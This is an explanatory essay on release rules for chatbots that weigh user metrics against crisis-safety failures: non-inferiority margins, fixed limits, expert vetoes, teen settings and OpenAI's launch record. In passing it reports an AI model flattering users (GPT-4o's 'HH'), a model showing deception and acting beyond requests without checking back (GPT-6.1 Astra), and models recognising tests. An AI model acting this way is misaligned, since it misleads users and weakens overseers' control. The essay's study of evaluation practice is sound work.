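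Every rule trades false refusals against crisis failures, and a weighted score at least makes the company write down how it weighs them. But a team that prefers B can get it chosen by arguing for a k of 20 instead of 25, and nobody has the evidence to say which is right. The result also depends on how many harmless requests the product receives. With ten times as many, B would win at any k below about 222, although it would be just as dangerous for someone in crisis.

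### Fixed limits before user metrics

A company can instead set a limit, such as failures in 2.5% of tested crisis conversations, and compare user metrics only among versions that stay below it. This rule excludes B, and C beats A on the user metrics. The company can't release B until it handles crises better, no matter how many people return to it. Meta says it uses this kind of procedure for its characters.

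However, this rule gives a version no credit for reducing failures further once it is below the limit. A version that failed 2.4% of the time and raised return visits by 0.9% would beat C. Over several releases, choosing versions by user metrics could raise the failure rate until it was just under the limit. The company can reduce this problem by counting failures as well as return visits when it chooses among versions that pass.

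A limit also has to allow for chance. If a version fails in 24 of 1,000 conversations, its measured rate is 2.4%, but its true rate could easily be 3.2%. And a limit covers only what the company tests. For example, HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, passed every check that could have blocked it.

### A margin that the data must rule out

When Facebook weakened its demotion of harmful posts, it used sessions as a guardrail metric and let the amount of harm vary. A company can instead make crisis failures the guardrail. It then needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest increase in these failures it will accept, and the data must rule out a larger one. The idea comes from drug trials, where a new drug that is easier to take may be worth having if it works almost as well as the old one.

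An ordinary significance test assumes that two versions are equally safe unless the data show a difference, while a non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is unacceptably worse unless the data show that it isn't. The choice matters most when there is little data. Suppose the company had graded only 1,000 conversations per version, and A had failed in 20 and B in 30. That difference isn't statistically significant, so a company that required only "no significant decline" would release B, even though the data would be compatible with a rise in the failure rate of about 2.1 percentage points, four times the margin.

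For the non-inferiority test, the company calculates an upper limit on the worsening:

upper limit = (p₂ − p₁) + 1.645 × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

p₁ is the current version's failure rate, p₂ is the new version's, and n is the number of graded conversations per version. The 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 5% level, so a version worse by exactly the margin would pass 5% of the time. With 9,700 conversations per version, the upper limit is 0.44 points for C and 1.37 points for B, so C passes and B doesn't.

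How many conversations are enough depends on the margin, m. If the true failure rate is unchanged at p, an 80% chance of passing requires

n = 6.18 × 2p(1 − p) / m²

For p = 0.02 and m = 0.005, this gives about 9,700 conversations per arm, assuming the new version is exactly as safe as the old one. If C is really 0.1 percentage points worse, as it appears to be, it would pass only about 63% of the time with that many conversations. Raising its chance of passing to 80% would take about 15,500 per arm.

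Grading errors further increase the number of conversations needed. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly marks 2% of good replies as failures. A true rise of 0.5 points in the failure rate then shows up as 0.44 points, with more noise, and each arm needs about 23,100 conversations. Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the sample needed, because both tend to fail on the same hard prompts. If half of each version's failures occur on prompts where the other also fails, about 4,900 shared prompts are enough. Running 10,000 different prompts is better than running 1,000 prompts ten times each, because the repeats mostly reveal the same weaknesses.

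Published test sets are smaller than this. With 1,000 separate conversations per version and a failure rate of 8%, roughly as in OpenAI's October 2025 mental health test, a company could reliably rule out only an increase in that rate of about three percentage points or more.

A company can get more conversations by replaying past ones with the candidate model, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that OpenAI now calls this Deployment Simulation and found that it improved risk estimates and made models less likely to recognise that they were in a test. But at the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025, a company would have to search about 19 million ordinary messages to find 9,700 with signs of suicidal thoughts.

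The margin's main weakness is that small increases can add up over many releases. If the failure rate starts at 2% and ten releases in a row each raise it by 0.2 points, it reaches 4%, although no single release came close to the margin. A company can prevent this by comparing every candidate with the same reference version as well as with its predecessor, or by adding a fixed limit on the failure rate.

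### An expert veto

Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's testers did with HH. If those testers had held a veto, they could have stopped the launch until someone investigated why the model felt wrong.

A veto is less useful for small changes in how often a model fails. A clinician who reads 100 crisis conversations from each version should expect about two failures from A and three from B, a difference too small to base a decision on. But the clinician might notice that A's failures are responses that don't mention a helpline, while B sometimes encourages the person's plan, a difference that a count of failures wouldn't show.

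A veto risks replacing users' preferences with those of a few employees, who may not even agree with one another. Experts also have a reason to be too cautious, because people may blame them for a death but will rarely trace a false refusal back to them. A company could require a written reason for each veto that refers to its published standard, have a second expert review that reason within a week, and turn each confirmed concern into a test for later models. It should also record how often vetoes block something harmless.

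### Questions weeks later

A company could ask a random sample of users, two weeks after a conversation, whether it had helped and whether they regretted anything they did because of it. Someone could report that an answer about a medicine was useful, or that they regretted sending an angry message the chatbot had drafted. These answers are closer to what users prefer on reflection than a thumbs-up during the conversation.

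But they would do little to separate B from C. At OpenAI's 2025 rates, a sample of 10,000 users would include only about 15 who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The people worst affected may also be the least likely to answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users have serious regrets. If 10% of them and 40% of everyone else reply, only 1.3% of the answers will mention regret, instead of 5%.

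Delayed questions are more useful as a check on the other metrics. If users in the arm with more return visits also report more regret, the company should stop treating those visits as a benefit. The answers take weeks to collect, so the company would probably need to release the new version gradually in the meantime.

### Settings that users choose

A company may be able to set different levels of caution for different users. It could let adults turn off routine caveats or ask for blunter criticism, while keeping crisis replies the same for everyone. In the example, the company would release C and let users adjust how C handles harmless requests. It wouldn't offer B, because few people can sensibly decide in advance to accept worse help in a crisis.

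Letting users choose their own settings accommodates differences between them that an average hides. But most people keep the default, as Instagram found with hidden like counts, so the company still has to choose a good one. Someone becoming manic may also turn off behaviour that would have helped them, so the company could let people tighten a setting at once but loosen it only after a short delay. Settings can't cover requests that endanger others, because the person at risk isn't the one choosing.

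### Using the rules together

These rules miss different things, so a company can combine them. It would first reject any version that exceeds a fixed limit or fails the margin test, then let experts object to anything the tests didn't cover. It would use user metrics to choose among the remaining versions and delayed questions to check that choice after release.

The drawback is clearest if C doesn't exist. The company would then keep A, and users would keep getting twice as many false refusals as they would with B. That is a good reason to fix B's crisis replies quickly rather than release B as it is. OpenAI's experience with safe completions suggests that developers who look for a version like C can often find one.

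### OpenAI's record since April 2025

OpenAI adopted something like this combination after withdrawing HH. It promised to block launches over behaviour problems regardless of A/B test results, even if it could measure the problems only roughly or only testers had noticed them. It also said it would add sycophancy to its launch evaluations and publish known limitations with each update.

Soon afterwards, in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, on a test where lower is better. From a sample of live replies, the company estimated that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This was a good use of live data because the company counted a fault it had defined beforehand instead of asking whether people liked the model.

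Later cards are less informative about flattery. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August 2026 default models, give no sycophancy score. The table of contents of the September card for GPT-6 Astra lists no sycophancy heading under safety, health or alignment. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally. Both cards report mental health tests, which have included emotional reliance since October 2025 and overlap with sycophancy. But a model can flatter someone about a business plan without encouraging emotional reliance, so outsiders can't tell whether the current checks would stop another HH.

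In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than its predecessor on gore and disallowed sexual content, as well as on self-harm. OpenAI added a filter for graphic erotic content, which is a reasonable response to a measured fault. For self-harm, it relied on the live experiment's count of bad replies. That is consistent with the 2025 promise, unlike counting return visits, but OpenAI published no margin for the count. The card also describes two models as comparable whenever the difference between them isn't statistically significant, a standard that B would have met with 1,000 conversations.

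The best evidence that OpenAI will block a launch over behaviour is its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Ray reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. OpenAI gave up a lot by withholding it, since people expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

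With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before wide use inside the company, and an initial period of restricted internal use. So GPT-6.1 Astra shows that tests of behaviour can now stop a release. It doesn't show what happens when those tests conflict with good user metrics, because nobody has reported that the model had won a live experiment. Deception by a model that can act on its own is also a more obvious danger than flattery, so it is an easier reason to stop a release.

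Development continued after the decision. OpenAI published a card for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October (*Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), and one for GPT-6.2 on 17 November (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). A delay of seven weeks between cancelling one Astra model and releasing the next is a much smaller setback than a company might fear when it first adopts a rule like this.

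### What Anthropic and Google say about engagement

Anthropic has published a standard for engagement, though not the metrics it uses. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about someone is. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn programming. This comes close to making users' reflective preferences the standard. But Anthropic appears not to have said how it would detect a version of Claude that brought people back for the wrong reasons, or whether such a finding would stop a launch.

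Google's guidelines for its Gemini app aim for it to be as helpful as possible while avoiding harm, but they don't appear to cover whether a rise in return visits counts as evidence of help. Of the three companies, OpenAI has said the most about its launch decisions, partly because it had to explain a failure. The other two companies' silence is weak evidence of how well they make such decisions.

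### Separate settings for teenagers

Age is the clearest case where companies set different levels of caution for different users. OpenAI says it gives adults as much freedom as possible without causing harm, and that it puts safety ahead of freedom and privacy for teenagers. It estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and uses the under-18 version when it is unsure of someone's age.

For users it believes to be under 18, OpenAI trains its models not to take part in romantic role-play, encourage dangerous challenges or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. Some of its settings for teenagers directly concern engagement, such as turning off infinite scrolling by default in Sora, its video product.

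The threshold for classifying a user as a minor is also a caution setting. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors. A cautious threshold might identify 95 of them but also give 90 adults the teenage version. A looser threshold might identify 80 minors and give 18 adults the teenage version. The looser threshold spares 72 adults restrictions they don't need but gives 15 more minors the adult version. A live experiment would probably favour it, because the adults would be happier and few teenagers would complain about getting the adult version.

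OpenAI began publishing separate under-18 tests with the August 2026 models, which did about as well as the GPT-5.5 versions it compared them with. GPT-6 Astra then scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, also gives under-18 tests their own section. An average over all ages could hide a decline among teenagers, so these tests need separate results and their own margin. OpenAI hasn't published that margin.

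Outside testers were less impressed by the finished product. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports on the same Common Sense Media assessment that found failures in alerts to parents. Robbie Torney, the organisation's head of AI programmes, said the teenage version also did little more than the earlier ChatGPT to avoid acting like a friend or simply doing teenagers' homework for them. These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI tests for replies that break its policies, and doing a teenager's homework may not break one. But they suggest that a company can stay within its own limits and still not deliver what it has promised parents.

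### Who should set the limit

All of these rules, except letting users choose freely, depend on a limit, margin or weight that somebody has to choose. The 0.5-point margin in the example is a judgement about how many extra failures to accept. If a million crisis conversations took place each week and failed at the tested rates, that margin would allow almost 5,000 more failures a week. A defender of live experiments can fairly ask why this judgement should outweigh the behaviour of millions of users.

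People who set a limit can give reasons for it before they know which version it will favour, and others can criticise those reasons. Those setting the limit can also consider people who never use the product. But these advantages don't make a company the right body to choose the limit. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding the model but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

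Experts are the best source for some parts of the decision. Clinicians can say which replies endanger a suicidal person, and virologists can say which instructions would help someone make a weapon. But their training doesn't qualify them to decide how many false refusals other people should accept to prevent one dangerous reply. If they work for the company, they may also feel pressure to choose a limit that its next model can meet.

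Public input is better suited to that question of values. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, so asking people made a difference. But it is easier to agree that a chatbot should be honest than to choose between failure rates of 2% and 2.5%. A majority may also give too little weight to a rare condition that none of them has. A smaller group that heard from clinicians, patients and people whose harmless requests a model had refused could probably give a more useful answer.

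A law binds every company, so a cautious developer has less reason to worry about losing users to a rival that warns less. This matters when competition prompts memos like OpenAI's "code red". Legislators also have a better claim than a company to speak for third parties. But laws change slowly and tend to regulate procedures. California's SB 243, for example, doesn't specify how often a chatbot may fail to follow its suicide protocol. A law that set a precise number could become outdated within a few model releases, or encourage companies to train for the official test.

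Liability doesn't require anyone to choose a number in advance. In American negligence law, a well-known formula from the judge Learned Hand says that someone should take a precaution if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

If $1 million of extra crisis training would remove a 10% chance of a $20 million harm, a company should pay for it, because the expected harm is $2 million. The possibility of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to do this calculation honestly. But liability works badly when victims can't trace the harm to a chatbot, or when a disaster would cost more than the company could pay. It may also make models too cautious, because people rarely sue when a chatbot refuses to answer a question.

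In a sensible division of labour, experts would define what counts as a failure, and the law would set minimum protections and require outside checks. Public input could guide how much inconvenience those protections justify, and liability would give companies a reason to look for risks the law had missed. A company would still choose many limits itself within those bounds, and it should publish them, with its reasons, before it tests the model.

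### What live tests can tell the people who set limits

Live experiments can show the people who set a limit what its drawbacks are. In the example, choosing C over B means half a percentage point more false refusals and slightly fewer return visits. If the company reads a sample of the refused requests, it can also learn who is wrongly refused, such as nurses asking about doses. Without this information, the people setting the limit may assume that more caution has no drawbacks.

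A live test can also show whether a fault found offline appears in ordinary conversations, if the company grades enough replies and reports how many it graded. And it can compare two replies that clinicians already consider safe, by measuring which one leads more people to contact a helpline. In both cases, someone has decided what counts as a good result before the test begins.

Sometimes the results should change the limit. If a filter turns out to block thousands of harmless questions for every dangerous one, whoever set the limit should reconsider it openly. They should apply the new limit to later candidates, after fresh tests, instead of to the version whose results they have just seen. A company that raised its margin from 0.5 points to 1.5 after seeing B's results could announce that B had passed, but it would have chosen that margin because B was popular.
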